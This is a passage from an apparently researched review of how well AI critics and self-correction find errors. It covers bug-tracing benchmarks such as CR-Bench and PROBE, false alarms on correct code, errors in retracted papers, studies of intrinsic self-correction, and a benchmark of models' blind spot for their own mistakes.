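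Opus 5 did very well at picking out altered experiment designs but was near chance at predicting which proposals experts would prefer. The two tasks differ in more than the origin of the flaws, since a proposal can be methodologically sound and still not be worth the effort. But developers cannot infer from a critic's high score on planted flaws that it will help raters judge research ideas.

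## Tests on real defects in software and published papers

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested AI review with 100 errors planted in ten papers, and lists as its most important limitation that nobody knows how well planted errors represent natural ones. Researchers can avoid this problem by collecting flaws discovered after the work was finished. Software projects record every change, so researchers can trace a bug reported in June to the change that introduced it in March, then ask a critic to review that change. For published papers, they can use retractions and corrections.

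### Tracing a bug to the change that introduced it

Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-BENCH*, started from a public collection of bug reports and fixes in large projects such as Django. They processed each bug as follows:

1. They restored the code to its state before the fix and ran `git blame`, a command that shows which recorded change last touched each line, on the lines that the fix removed.
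2. They looked up the pull request that had added those lines. A pull request is a proposed set of changes that other developers review before it joins the project. If the lines came from several pull requests, they dropped the bug, because no single review could have caught it.
3. They asked a language model whether a reviewer could reasonably have detected the bug at the time, and dropped it if not.
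4. They reworded the bug report as the comment that a reviewer should have written.

Suppose a project had merged the file-access function with its faulty `startswith()` check, and a user later reported that it opened a file in `/safedir_private`. The fix would replace that line, and `git blame` would lead to the pull request that introduced it. The critic would then review that pull request without seeing the user's report.

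This produced 584 cases, including 174 that the researchers also verified by hand. An earlier rater had noticed each of the natural bugs used to test CriticGPT, but nobody stopped the bugs in this collection from getting into the projects. If people reviewed the pull requests properly, a critic's recall on these bugs estimates what share of the bugs missed by human reviewers it would catch.

The collection probably contains too few omissions, such as forgotten checks, because `git blame` has nothing to trace when a fix only adds lines. Step 3 also screens out bugs that seemed undetectable, which should make recall higher than it would be on all bugs.

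### More bugs found, and more noise

The critics reviewed the changed lines and the pull request's description. Some wrote their comments in a single pass, while others wrote a first draft and were then told to look for missed bugs and refine their comments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified each comment as a hit on the known bug, another valid suggestion, or noise (wrong, irrelevant or insignificant).

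| Critic | Known bugs found | Useful comments for each noise comment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, single pass | 27.0% | 5.11 |
| GPT-5.2, told to search again | 32.8% | 1.95 |
| GPT-5-mini, single pass | 18.4% | 2.89 |
| GPT-5-mini, told to search again | 27.6% | 0.91 |

GPT-5.2's gain was ten more bugs out of 174, so chance may explain part of it. The published rates imply that its noisy comments rose from about 1.2 to 2.2 per pull request. CriticGPT's longer critiques had the same trade-off between finding more bugs and adding noise. After the second search, GPT-5-mini had more noisy comments than useful ones.

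GPT-5.2's precision was 3.6% in a single pass and 5.1% with the second search. These figures count a comment as correct only if it identifies the one known bug, so they aren't evidence of many false alarms. The judge considered 84% of the single-pass comments useful. GPT-5.2 is no longer one of the newest models, so its recall is a poor guide to what current critics would find.

### Defects that need outside context

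Pereira and colleagues also compared recall across kinds of bug. The critics did comparatively well on structural bugs (faults in the code's logic or arrangement) and on faults in the connections between components. None of them found a memory bug. When the researchers grouped bugs by effect, recall was highest for those that harm speed or reliability and lower for those that make software hard to use or stop it from doing what users need. The critics also found severe bugs more often than minor ones.

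The researchers explain that an inefficient loop or a missing error handler is often visible in the changed lines, but judging whether a function does what users need may require other files or knowledge of the environment where the software runs. Memory bugs usually show up only when the program runs.

This is plausible, but most of the comparisons rest on few cases. Structural bugs make up 79.9% of the verified set, which leaves about 35 cases for the seven other categories. Only about 12 cases are low severity. The account of data bugs also seems inconsistent, because it reports large gains from the second search but describes only the single-pass GPT-5.2 critic as acceptable.

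Access to the whole project improved OpenAI's newer code reviewer, but *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) found that agents with this access still missed most known bugs. This suggests that a lack of context is not the main problem. The researchers collected 2,457 bugs that were present in 20 software projects on 1 January 2025 and that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. Ten models then searched the old versions of the projects. The best recall was 20.8%, from GPT-5.6 Sol at high reasoning effort.

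Recall depended heavily on how the researchers organised the search. When they asked an agent to audit a whole project, it reported a handful of bugs and found less than 1% of the known ones. Dividing the files into small groups and auditing each in a separate session raised recall about tenfold. Raising GPT-5.6 Luna's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest also increased its recall, from 5.3% to 17.3%. Its precision stayed near 7%, so it found more of the known bugs mainly by making more reports overall.

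Most of the other reports were real bugs. A panel of models confirmed 84% of the sampled findings that did not match a known bug, and a human grader agreed with the panel on 93% of the findings that both could decide. The agents were finding different bugs from the ones that maintainers fixed:

| Type of bug | Share of maintainers' fixes | Share of agents' findings |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic or comparison | 9.9% | 18.5% |
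| Unhandled degenerate value | 9.1% | 13.9% |
| Missing branch for a supported kind of input | 18.0% | 7.7% |
| Missing entry in a dispatch or lookup table | 5.1% | 0.7% |
| Advertised feature not implemented | 4.7% | 2.6% |

These figures are shares of findings, not miss rates, but they suggest that the agents had trouble with only certain kinds of omissions. A reader can often see from the code alone that nothing handles a degenerate value, which is an extreme input such as an empty list. But to notice a missing branch or table entry, the reader has to know which inputs the software is supposed to accept.

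Access to the other files provides only part of the missing context. Bugs that appear only in a particular environment made up 10.8% of maintainers' fixes but 4.7% of agents' findings. Bugs that somebody has to spot by looking at the output made up 3.8% of the fixes and 0.7% of the findings. The agents mostly read code, and Paina and colleagues suggest that agents might find more of the bugs that maintainers fix if they used the software as its users do.

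Repeating the audit recovered few of the missed bugs. Muse Spark 1.3 found an average of 15.9% of them per run and 26.7% across five runs. Five runs would have found about 58% if each had an independent 15.9% chance of finding each bug. Different models also tended to miss the same bugs. When all nine Luna runs had found a bug, another model found it 87% of the time, compared with 5% when none had.

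The type of bug explains little of this difference. The researchers sorted the bugs into 33 types and calculated that, if the runs had picked bugs at random within each type, the two rates would have been between 12% and 17%. Most of the lasting misses are therefore particular bugs that are hard for models, and a developer could not predict them from the type alone.

A manual check rejected 12 of 100 entries sampled from the list of known bugs. If 12% of the whole list is wrong and the agents matched none of those entries, the best recall would rise to about 24%. The list also leaves out bugs that nobody has fixed.

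### Defects that human reviewers raised

In *From Static to Dynamic*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) built MCR-Bench, a test based on defects that people had raised during review. Its 2,269 tasks come from pull requests that averaged 3.8 rounds of comments and revisions. The researchers excluded changes that were later found to have introduced bugs, so the test leaves out the kind of flaw that CR-Bench collects. The models also saw the earlier discussion, where a reviewer might already have described the defect. Both choices probably make recall higher than it would be for a critic working alone on flaws that people had missed.

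Seven models each found between 34% and 63% of the defects. Average recall across the models was 56% for missing or inadequate checks and 50% for faulty logic, but about 40% for performance problems and 39% for poorly organised code. Recall for security problems was 42%, but this figure is uncertain because they made up less than 1% of all defects.

The hard categories were largely the same across models. Missing checks were among the two easiest categories for all seven, which fits how readily the agents reported unhandled values in PROBE. There were exceptions, such as code layout problems, which were the third-easiest category for DeepSeek V3.2 and the hardest for Qwen3 Max.

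As in CR-Bench, the models generally found severe defects more often, with an average recall of 52% for major and critical defects and 40% for minor ones. Severe defects tend to leave clearer signs in the code and the discussion. But average recall was only 42% for defects serious enough to block further work.

The models also had to state whether each defect was new, still open, resolved or reopened. They were graded on this only for defects they had found, and their accuracy ranged from 44% to 80%. In 38% of the mistakes, a model described a resolved defect as new, which would send a rater looking for a problem that somebody had already fixed. In another 16%, a model described an open defect as resolved, which could lead a rater to drop a real problem.

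Four programmers who examined the models' misses attributed 25% of them to losing track of a defect from an earlier round, 15% to treating a partial fix as complete and 7% to accepting the developer's claims without checking the code. These causes depend on a history of revisions, so they matter less to a critic that reviews a single answer. Another 23% involved dependencies on other files or later effects in the program, and 22% required reasoning about what the code was meant to do. The programmers inferred these causes from the models' output, and nobody tested whether the models would have caught the defects if given the missing information.

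### Objections to correct code

Researchers who test critics on real projects rarely know that any part of the code is free of bugs, so false alarms are hard to count. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, instead used more than 700 short programming tasks, each with a correct program and a buggy one. Five models read a description of the task and judged whether a program satisfied it, without running any tests. Many of the bugs were inserted, and the models are now old.

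Asking for more detail made the models reject more programs, including correct ones. On one set of tasks, GPT-4o rejected 36% of the correct programs when it only had to answer yes or no, and 88% when it also had to explain each rejection and repair the code. The share of buggy programs it accepted fell from 3.7% to zero, but a critic that objects to nearly every program gives a rater little help in finding the bad ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed less. On another set of tasks, the share of correct programs it rejected rose from 26% to 36%, while the share of buggy programs it accepted fell from 2.4% to 0.6%.

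Nearly half of the model's 4,190 explanations for rejecting a correct program described a supposed logic error, often without giving an input that would make the program fail. Another 14% cited a requirement that was not in the task. Few were about style or speed. A rater could quickly dismiss a complaint about style, but might need several minutes to confirm that an alleged logic error does not exist.

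The models sometimes rejected a buggy program correctly but misidentified the bug. Their explanations for correct rejections matched the recorded type of bug in 38% to 75% of cases, depending on the model and the set of tasks. The explanations matched the recorded symptom more than 90% of the time, but this is a weak test because "incorrect output" would describe most of the bugs.

The lower figures probably exaggerate the problem, since an explanation can point to the right line and still not match the answer key. In one published example, a loop meant to count digits stops when the number reaches 12 instead of 0. The model quoted the faulty condition and explained that the loop ended too soon, which would have led a rater to the bug. GPT-4o, which graded the explanations, counted this one as a mismatch because the model labeled the bug missing logic and the answer key listed it as a wrong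 value.

Jin and Chen reduced wrongful rejections by testing the repairs that the models proposed. They ran both the original and the repaired program, and overturned the rejection if both passed the tests and behaved alike, or if only the original passed. On the first set of tasks, GPT-4o's rate of wrongful rejections fell from 89% to 40%, while the share of buggy programs it accepted rose only to 0.4%. But the check relied partly on the benchmark's own tests, and a rater often has no such tests.

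*CIVER* (Song, Haque and colleagues, 2026) uses repairs to check individual comments on real code. It trains a system whose confidence in a comment should drop after a repair to the alleged defect and stay the same after an unrelated edit. The system could tell defective code from the repaired version in 77% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Such a filter can remove false alarms but cannot add flaws that the critic never mentioned.

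### Errors that led to corrections and retractions

Published papers rarely come with tests, but authors and journals sometimes confirm that a paper contains a serious error. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) introduced SPOT, a collection of 91 such errors that occurred naturally and were either acknowledged by the authors or documented in a retraction notice. The best model at the time found 21.1% of them.

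This answer key can still lead to wrong scores for a critic. An author's note may mention only one of several results that an error affects, so a model that points to another affected result can be marked as having missed the error. A paper may also contain smaller errors that nobody recorded, and a correct comment about one of these would look like a false alarm.

*Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher recall on part of the collection. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of the errors in a single pass, and Google's full tool, built on the same model, found 89.7%. The tool divides a paper into overlapping sections, uses more computation on the difficult ones and has separate agents check each section. Another agent combines their reports and uses web search to catch invented references.

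These scores are not directly comparable with 21.1%. The researchers tested only 29 errors in equations and proofs from mathematics and computer science, whereas SPOT as a whole contains many errors in images, such as duplicated figures. They also used a more lenient grader, which accepted any description logically equivalent to the recorded error. Better models surely account for some of the improvement, but it is unclear from these figures how much. The retraction notices are public, so the model might have seen some in training, and the full tool might have found them through web search.

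The comparison between the single pass and the full tool is more informative because both used the same model, papers and grader. The tool found 26 of the 29 errors and the single pass found 16, so the model could find at least 10 of the 13 errors that the single pass missed. In one case, the single pass accepted a false claim about maps between mathematical spaces, while the tool constructed a counterexample that undermined the paper's main theorem.

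The benchmark scores do not include the number of false objections. Jayaram and colleagues explain why repeating a single pass would create a lot of checking work. Suppose each pass raises ten objections and has a 10% chance of finding a critical error. Ten independent passes would find the error about 65% of the time, but someone would have to check around 100 objections.

### Reviewers in everyday use

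Google offered an earlier version of its tool to authors who were about to submit papers to two computer science conferences, STOC and ICML. The tool reviewed more than 4,700 submissions, and 857 authors answered a survey. More than 90% called the feedback very or mostly helpful. Among respondents, 12% at STOC, which specialises in theory, and 35% at ICML reported that the tool had found a significant theoretical problem that took more than an hour to fix. The authors had missed some of these errors for months.

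False alarms were a problem here too. Only 56% of the STOC respondents and 65% of the ICML respondents said all or most of the feedback was factually grounded, and false claims that a proof was wrong were among the most common complaints. Authors who found the tool useful may have been more likely to answer the survey.

The survey provides no estimate of recall, because authors could report only the errors that the tool had pointed out to them. OpenAI's recall test of its deployed code reviewer covered only confirmed problems. A developer could estimate what a deployed reviewer misses by waiting for users to report bugs and tracing them to changes that the reviewer had approved, much as Pereira and colleagues did with changes that people had approved. Recent changes would at first seem to have fewer bugs than they do, because users would not yet have had time to find them.

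The large number of software vulnerabilities that AI found in 2026 likewise does not show what share it missed. In *One Bug, Hundreds Behind*, Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) used a language model to search the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for repetitions of bugs that developers had already fixed elsewhere. It flagged 22,568 possible problems. The researchers checked 400 and confirmed 246, or about 62%. If the sample was representative, the search found nearly 14,000 real problems, but that could be 90% of the total or 10%, depending on how many the kernel contains.

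## Studies of models checking their own reasoning without outside feedback

Bug reports and retractions can take months, so a developer who wants an immediate check can ask a model to look for errors in its own answer and revise it. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction when the model gets no test result, reference answer or other outside signal. In 2023 experiments, it usually made reasoning worse. Newer models often improve their answers by reviewing them, mainly on tasks where answers are easy to check.

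### The 2023 experiments

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, used three prompts in a row:

1. The model answers a question.
2. The model reviews its answer and reports any problems.
3. The model answers the question again with its own review in view.

They allowed up to two rounds of review and revision. The questions included school mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions about common sense. These are the percentages of right answers:

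| Model | Questions | First answer | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Mathematics | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | Common sense | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | Mathematics | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 | Common sense | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Mathematics | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | Mathematics | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |

Every model ended below its starting accuracy on every set of questions. Some of the smaller drops could be due to chance, since all the models except GPT-3.5 answered at most 200 questions per set.

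The wording of the request probably made some results worse. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were told to "find problems" with their answers, which implies that there are some. When Huang and colleagues instead asked GPT-4-Turbo to verify whether its answer was correct and explain why, it scored 91.0% on mathematics, half a percentage point below its first attempt. But Llama 2 lost accuracy with all three wordings tested.

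Earlier studies had reported gains because they used the answer key to decide when to stop, so the model never got a chance to change a correct first answer. With this rule, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the common-sense questions rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. Guessing would raise it nearly as much, to 87.9%. Each question has five options, so a model that picks an untried option at random after each wrong answer would correct half of its errors in two rounds (1/4 + 3/4 × 1/3).

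Huang and colleagues found two other ways a study can overstate self-correction. One is to give the revised answer more computation. When three copies of GPT-3.5 criticised each other's solutions, they reached 83.0% on mathematics with nine responses in total, but a majority vote over nine independent answers reached 88.2%. The other is to leave part of the task out of the first prompt. In an earlier experiment, models had to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts, but the first prompt did not clearly ask for all of them. When Huang and colleagues stated this requirement in the first prompt, first drafts covered 81.8% of the concepts and revised drafts covered 75.1%.

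A model can also correct its answer after misidentifying the error. In one printed example, a host invites 16 guests and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of them will not come. Each bag costs $2, so the correct total is $24. GPT-3.5 first subtracted the four absent guests and then multiplied the remaining 12 by 0.75, which counted the absences twice and gave $18. In its review, it blamed the figure of 0.75 bags per guest, which came from the question, but its new calculation still reached $24. The benchmark counts this as a successful correction, although a rater who read the review would have learned the wrong reason for the error.

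### How revision lowers accuracy

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. It then revises its answers, correcting 5 of the 20 wrong ones and spoiling 6 of the 80 right ones. Its accuracy falls to 79%, even though it corrected 25% of its wrong answers and spoiled only 7.5% of its right ones.

In general:

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × r − a × s

Here a is the share of answers that are right at first, r is the share of wrong answers the model corrects, and s is the share of right answers it makes wrong. Accuracy stays the same when a = r/(r + s), which is about 77% in the example. With the same rates, a model that started at 50% would rise to nearly 59%. GPT-4 started at 95.5% on school mathematics, so r had to be 21 times s to keep its accuracy from falling.

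Accuracy after revision is therefore only indirect evidence of how well a model would work as a critic. If the model in the example showed its proposed changes to a rater who judged them all correctly, the rater would accept the five repairs and reject the six mistakes, and accuracy would rise to 85%.

### Separating detection from repair

A revision can fail because the model does not find the error or because it cannot fix it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, tested finding and fixing separately. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words, tracking objects that change hands and closing brackets in the right order. For four of the five kinds, at least three people without special expertise marked the first mistake, and they agreed almost perfectly. For the bracket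 puzzles, the researchers mostly used a program instead.

In one solution that sorts four words alphabetically, the fourth step leaves out "hypochlorite", but the final list has all four words in the right order. Someone who checked only the final answer would miss the mistake.

Five models were then asked to give the number of the first wrong step or report that there was none. GPT-4 did best, with 52.9% correct when it judged each step separately and 39.8% when it gave one verdict on the whole solution. Accuracy on solutions without mistakes was lower when steps were judged separately, which gives a model more chances to raise a false alarm. Most of these models were checking PaLM 2's work instead of their own, so the results apply to critics as well as to self-checking. PaLM 2 itself got at most 25% right, but most of the solutions selected for the test were ones it had gotten wrong, so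 its score is hard to compare with the others.

Tyen and colleagues tested whether PaLM 2 could repair a solution when told where its first mistake was. The model replaced that step with a different one and then redid the rest of the solution. As a control, the researchers had it do the same from a randomly chosen step.

| Task | Wrong answers repaired, true location | Wrong answers repaired, random location | Right answers spoiled, true location |
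|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% |
| Tracking objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% |
| Arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0% |
| Closing brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% |

Giving the models the true location of the mistake raised their repair rate to between 1.7 and 3.5 times the control rate. Tyen and colleagues concluded that finding mistakes was the main bottleneck. This seems right for those models, but repair was not reliable either. On every task, more than half of the wrong answers stayed wrong.

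Revision could turn a right answer into a wrong one even when the mistake was located correctly. As with the sorted words, a solution can contain a mistake and still reach the right answer, and redoing it can lose that answer. Tyen and colleagues calculate that a model with 99% accuracy on the object-tracking task would fall to 92.8%. The exact figure is uncertain because each estimate of how often right answers become wrong is based on only about 45 right answers.

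In simulations with an imperfect mistake detector, correction fixed more answers than it spoiled on most tasks once the detector located mistakes correctly 60% to 70% of the time. No prompted model reached that level overall. Small models trained on four of the five tasks and tested on the fifth located mistakes better than prompted PaLM 2 on four tasks, but they also fell short of that level.

*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) found that models struggled to find the first error in a student's solution, even when they had the reference solution.

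### Which tasks benefit from a second look

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested newer models on several kinds of task. One was to satisfy a logical formula, where a model can check its answer clause by clause. Others came from BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a varied set of reasoning problems, and from the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. The table gives the percentage of right answers before and after revision:

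| Model | Logical formulas | Reasoning, short answer | Reasoning, multiple choice | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 → 65.0 | 17.0 → 25.7 | 27.8 → 26.5 | 9.5 → 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 28.8 → 31.9 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 35.3 → 47.0 | 39.0 → 42.8 | 13.5 → 20.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9 | 38.2 → 43.4 | 42.0 → 47.8 | 16.5 → 23.5 |
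| Gemini Pro | 97.0 → 100 | 80.9 → 82.3 | 84.0 → 85.1 | 34.2 → 35.4 |

(The Gemini Pro row uses Gemini 2.5 Pro for the last column and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro for the others.)

Revision no longer generally lowers accuracy. On the logical formulas, it removed about two thirds of the errors on average, and the models seldom changed a right answer to a wrong one. Claude Haiku 4.5 never did, and it corrected almost three quarters of its wrong answers.

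Haiku's small gain on Humanity's Last Exam, by contrast, looks much more like the result of guessing again than of finding errors. It answered 11% of the questions correctly at first, then changed more than three quarters of those answers to wrong ones. It also corrected its wrong answers to about another 11% of the questions.

The reasoning problems show a similar pattern. Revision helped most with puzzles that involve working out who owns what from a list of clues, raising average accuracy by 16.2 points. It hurt most on film recommendations, lowering accuracy by 4.3 points. Stav and colleagues had two language models rate how easy the answers to each of 23 kinds of problem were to verify, and these ratings had a correlation of 0.65 with the average gain. Ratings of how much reasoning a problem required also predicted the gain, though less strongly.

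In word games, revision usually helped a little or made no clear difference. The exception was Haiku in Codenames, where a player gives a one-word clue to lead a partner to certain words. Haiku replaced its first clue in almost 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. When a model revises nearly everything, its decision to revise is almost no evidence that the first attempt was flawed.

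The gains are less convincing because the study by Stav and colleagues has both problems that Huang and colleagues identified. They did not compare revision with a majority vote that used the same amount of computation, and their prompts gave the second attempt an advantage. For the short-answer problems, they first told the model to act as a "precise short-answer engine", then asked it to examine the reasoning critically during the review. For the formulas, they told the model to check each clause in turn only during the review. Some of the improvement may therefore come from giving the model a better chance to reason. Still, the model repaired many failing assignments and left nearly all the correct ones alone, so it must have some ability to tell them apart.

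### Confidence while a solution is being written

Some systems ask a model to rate its confidence after each step of an answer and have it go back if the rating drops. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (Theron, 2026) tested whether the rating drops when the model makes a mistake. Four small open models (7 to 14.7 billion parameters) worked on school and competition mathematics problems. After every step, each model stated its confidence in that step and in the solution so far.

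Theron kept problems that a model sometimes solved and sometimes failed, so that its errors were not simply due to the problems being too hard for it. Claude Opus 5.5, which was given the reference solution, located the first wrong step. On a separate set with known errors, it found the exact step 85% of the time.

The models' average confidence in the solution at their first error was between 95.1% and 99.9%. Confidence dropped by ten points or more at 8.7% of Llama's errors and at no more than 1.6% of the other models' errors. Theron also calculated how often a wrong step got a lower confidence rating than a sound step at the same position in a solution, counting ties as half. The models scored between 50% and 56%, where chance would give 50%. A program that used these ratings to decide when to go back would do little better than one that decided at random.

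Theron then replaced the models' ratings with artificial ones, either 95% or 10%, and let the models continue. This table shows how often they reached the right final answer:

| Model | Wrong step, rated 95% | Wrong step, rated 10% | Sound step, rated 95% | Sound step, rated 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 27.5% | 92.6% | 89.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6% | 20.8% | 81.8% | 68.8% |
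| Mistral-7B | 4.7% | 8.4% | 69.7% | 62.1% |
| Phi-4 | 2.0% | 24.5% | 93.8% | 75.7% |

A low rating helped after a wrong step and hurt after a sound one, so the models evidently used the rating without checking whether it was justified. Llama gained 10.2 points in the first case and lost 13.0 in the second. If a separate monitor inserted the low ratings, about 56% of them would need to follow wrong steps for it to break even. False alarms also accumulate over a long solution. A monitor that wrongly flags 5% of sound steps will interrupt about 23% of solutions at least once during their first five sound steps.

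Theron concludes that detection is the main bottleneck, as Tyen and colleagues did. But repair was also weak in Theron's tests. Even when Theron told the model which step was wrong, the best success rate was 43%, achieved by Phi-4, which had only 25 suitable problems.

It is unclear why the model does not report doubt. It may be less likely to question a step because it has just written it, which would fit the blind spot that Tsui measured by changing who appeared to have made an error. It may be unable to judge the step at all. Or it may have an internal signal that is not reflected in the percentage it states, as the probes of Goel and colleagues suggest. Asking the same model to judge the unfinished solution in a separate prompt would help distinguish these explanations, but Theron did not test this.

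A model that rates each step as it writes also lacks evidence that only appears later. Suppose a solver halves a number of children that it should have doubled. Each later step follows correctly from the one before, and nothing looks wrong until the answer comes to 7.5 children. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) show formally in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* that a checker that tests only whether each step follows from the earlier ones cannot always find where the reasoning first goes wrong. Their method also checks whether each step is a sound basis for the next, then works back from the visible problem to its likely source. They report that it locates first errors better than existing methods.

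### Models trained to reason at length

Theron's models are ordinary chat models, and the results may not apply to models such as OpenAI's o1 or DeepSeek's R1. Those models were trained with reinforcement learning to write long reasoning before they answer, and they often go back and try another approach. During training, a model that corrects a mistake is more likely to reach the right answer and be rewarded. The reward depends on outside information about which answers are right, so these models can check their own reasoning without outside feedback during use partly because they received it in training.

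Reasoning models do much of their self-correction before giving a first answer, so comparing that answer with a later revision measures only the corrections made afterward. This may be why Gemini Pro gained little in the experiments of Stav and colleagues. On the short-answer problems, Gemini 3 Pro corrected about 9% of its remaining errors and changed about 0.5% of its right answers to wrong ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, 10.6% of all Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers went from wrong to right and 9.3% went from right to wrong, so even a strong model often could not tell which of its answers to expert-level questions it should change.

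Small reasoning models do not seem to be much better than other small models at diagnosing their own failures. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) gave models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters their own wrong solutions and the right answers. Each model had to write itself a hint that did not reveal the answer, then try again with the hint. Accuracy rose by only 4.4 points on average, even though the models retried only questions they had got wrong and so could not turn a right answer into a wrong one. R1-style reasoning models gained no more than the others.

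This is weak evidence about reasoning models in general. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan limited the models to between 256 and 2,048 tokens, which may cut off a model trained to reason at length. A good diagnosis can also fail as a hint if it isn't allowed to mention the answer. The small R1 model that Phan and colleagues tested recovered from some of its natural errors.

The broad claim from 2023 that asking a model to review its reasoning makes the reasoning worse no longer holds. Huang and colleagues' explanation was that models cannot properly judge whether their reasoning is correct. This is now false for answers that are easy to check, but still partly true for harder ones. For example, GPT-5.5 at its highest effort accepted more than a quarter of the invalid proofs that Kong and colleagues collected, even though it could reason at length about each one.

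### What outside feedback adds

Outside feedback gives a model evidence that does not depend on its own judgment of the answer. A failed test shows that a program is wrong even if the model that wrote it judged it correct. The error message may also help locate the mistake, and a passing test gives the model a reason not to change a working program. In Choi and colleagues' experiment, test output nearly tripled the share of gpt-oss-20b's wrong programs that GPT-5.2 repaired.

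In the example with 100 answers, a perfect outside check would keep the model from changing the 80 right ones. If the model still corrected only 5 of the 20 wrong ones, accuracy would rise to 85%. The check would also identify the 15 answers that were still wrong, so a rater would know not to rely on them.

Different kinds of feedback catch different errors. Huang and colleagues cite experiments in which search engines and calculators helped models verify and correct their answers. A search can supply a fact that the model never learned and could not produce by reflection. But search results may be wrong or irrelevant, and tests miss any failure they don't trigger.

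A proof checker such as Lean is stricter because it accepts a mathematical argument only if every step follows. A person or a model must first translate the argument into a formal language. Lean cannot check whether the formal statement means the same as the theorem in the paper, so a mathematician may still need to compare the two. Translation also takes time. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, OpenAI's model spent about 88 hours solving a problem about fluid motion, and formalising and verifying the result took another 17 hours.

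### The withdrawn mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an internal model, grouped into 372 families of results. Some of the results had been checked in Lean and others had not. The company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), which draws on reporting by Retraction Watch, explains that a sign error had invalidated a central argument in one manuscript and a construction used in the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 more manuscripts, including repairs to proofs, corrections to claims and an updated citation.

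Accounts differ on how the error was found. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI said it had discovered the problems in an internal audit. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) cites a report in Scientific American that the withdrawals came after experts had detected a significant error. Both could be true if the experts took part in the audit or contacted OpenAI during it. Neither account makes clear whether a person, a model or a proof checker first noticed the wrong sign, so the case can't be counted as a success for either self-checking or human review.

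The sign error does show that a strong model can leave a basic mistake in work it has had time to examine. OpenAI estimated that the average result took computation equivalent to about three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro. Lean would normally reject a sign error, so the faulty argument had presumably not been formalised. About 42% of the main results in the collection had a formal version. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. He was not surprised that one error had spread to several papers.

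The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts make up 2.4% of the collection, but this is not an error rate, because some revisions only clarified a point, the three withdrawals share one mistake, and nobody could have examined all 722 manuscripts in a day. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about the results without a formal proof.

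## Experiments that change only whose error it appears to be

Theron's small models may have stayed confident in their mistakes because they had just written them. Researchers can test this explanation by changing only who appears to have made an error.

### How Self-Correction Bench measures the gap

In Tsui's test, a wrong answer or faulty piece of reasoning stood either in the user's message, to which the model replied, or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model continued. Only the markers that show who is speaking differed. The measure is:

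blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's own) / (accuracy when the error is the user's)

Accuracy here is the share of cases where the model reaches the right final answer despite the error. Suppose a model recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message and 28.4% of the same errors in its own reply. Its blind spot is 1 − 0.284 / 0.80, or 64.5%. A model that recovered from 10% and 3.55% of them, respectively, would have the same blind spot, so the measure does not show how good a model is at correcting errors.

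The test has three sets of questions. The easiest contains 286 trivial ones, such as which letter comes after A, with an answer that is off by one or reversed. For the next set, GPT-4.1 put a mistake into one step of 1,313 solutions to school mathematics problems. The hardest set has 448 mathematics solutions with errors that a language model made naturally, though usually not the model being tested. These are the average results for 14 open models without training in long reasoning:

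| Questions | Right answers, user's error | Right answers, own error | Own error, followed by "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| School mathematics | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder mathematics | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

The average blind spot was 64.5%, compared with 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model from 2025. On the trivial questions, Sonnet 4 corrected 99.7% of the user's errors but only 42.7% of the same errors in its own reply. These models are no longer current, and their results varied widely. Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the trivial errors in its own reply, while Qwen3-14B corrected 0.4%.

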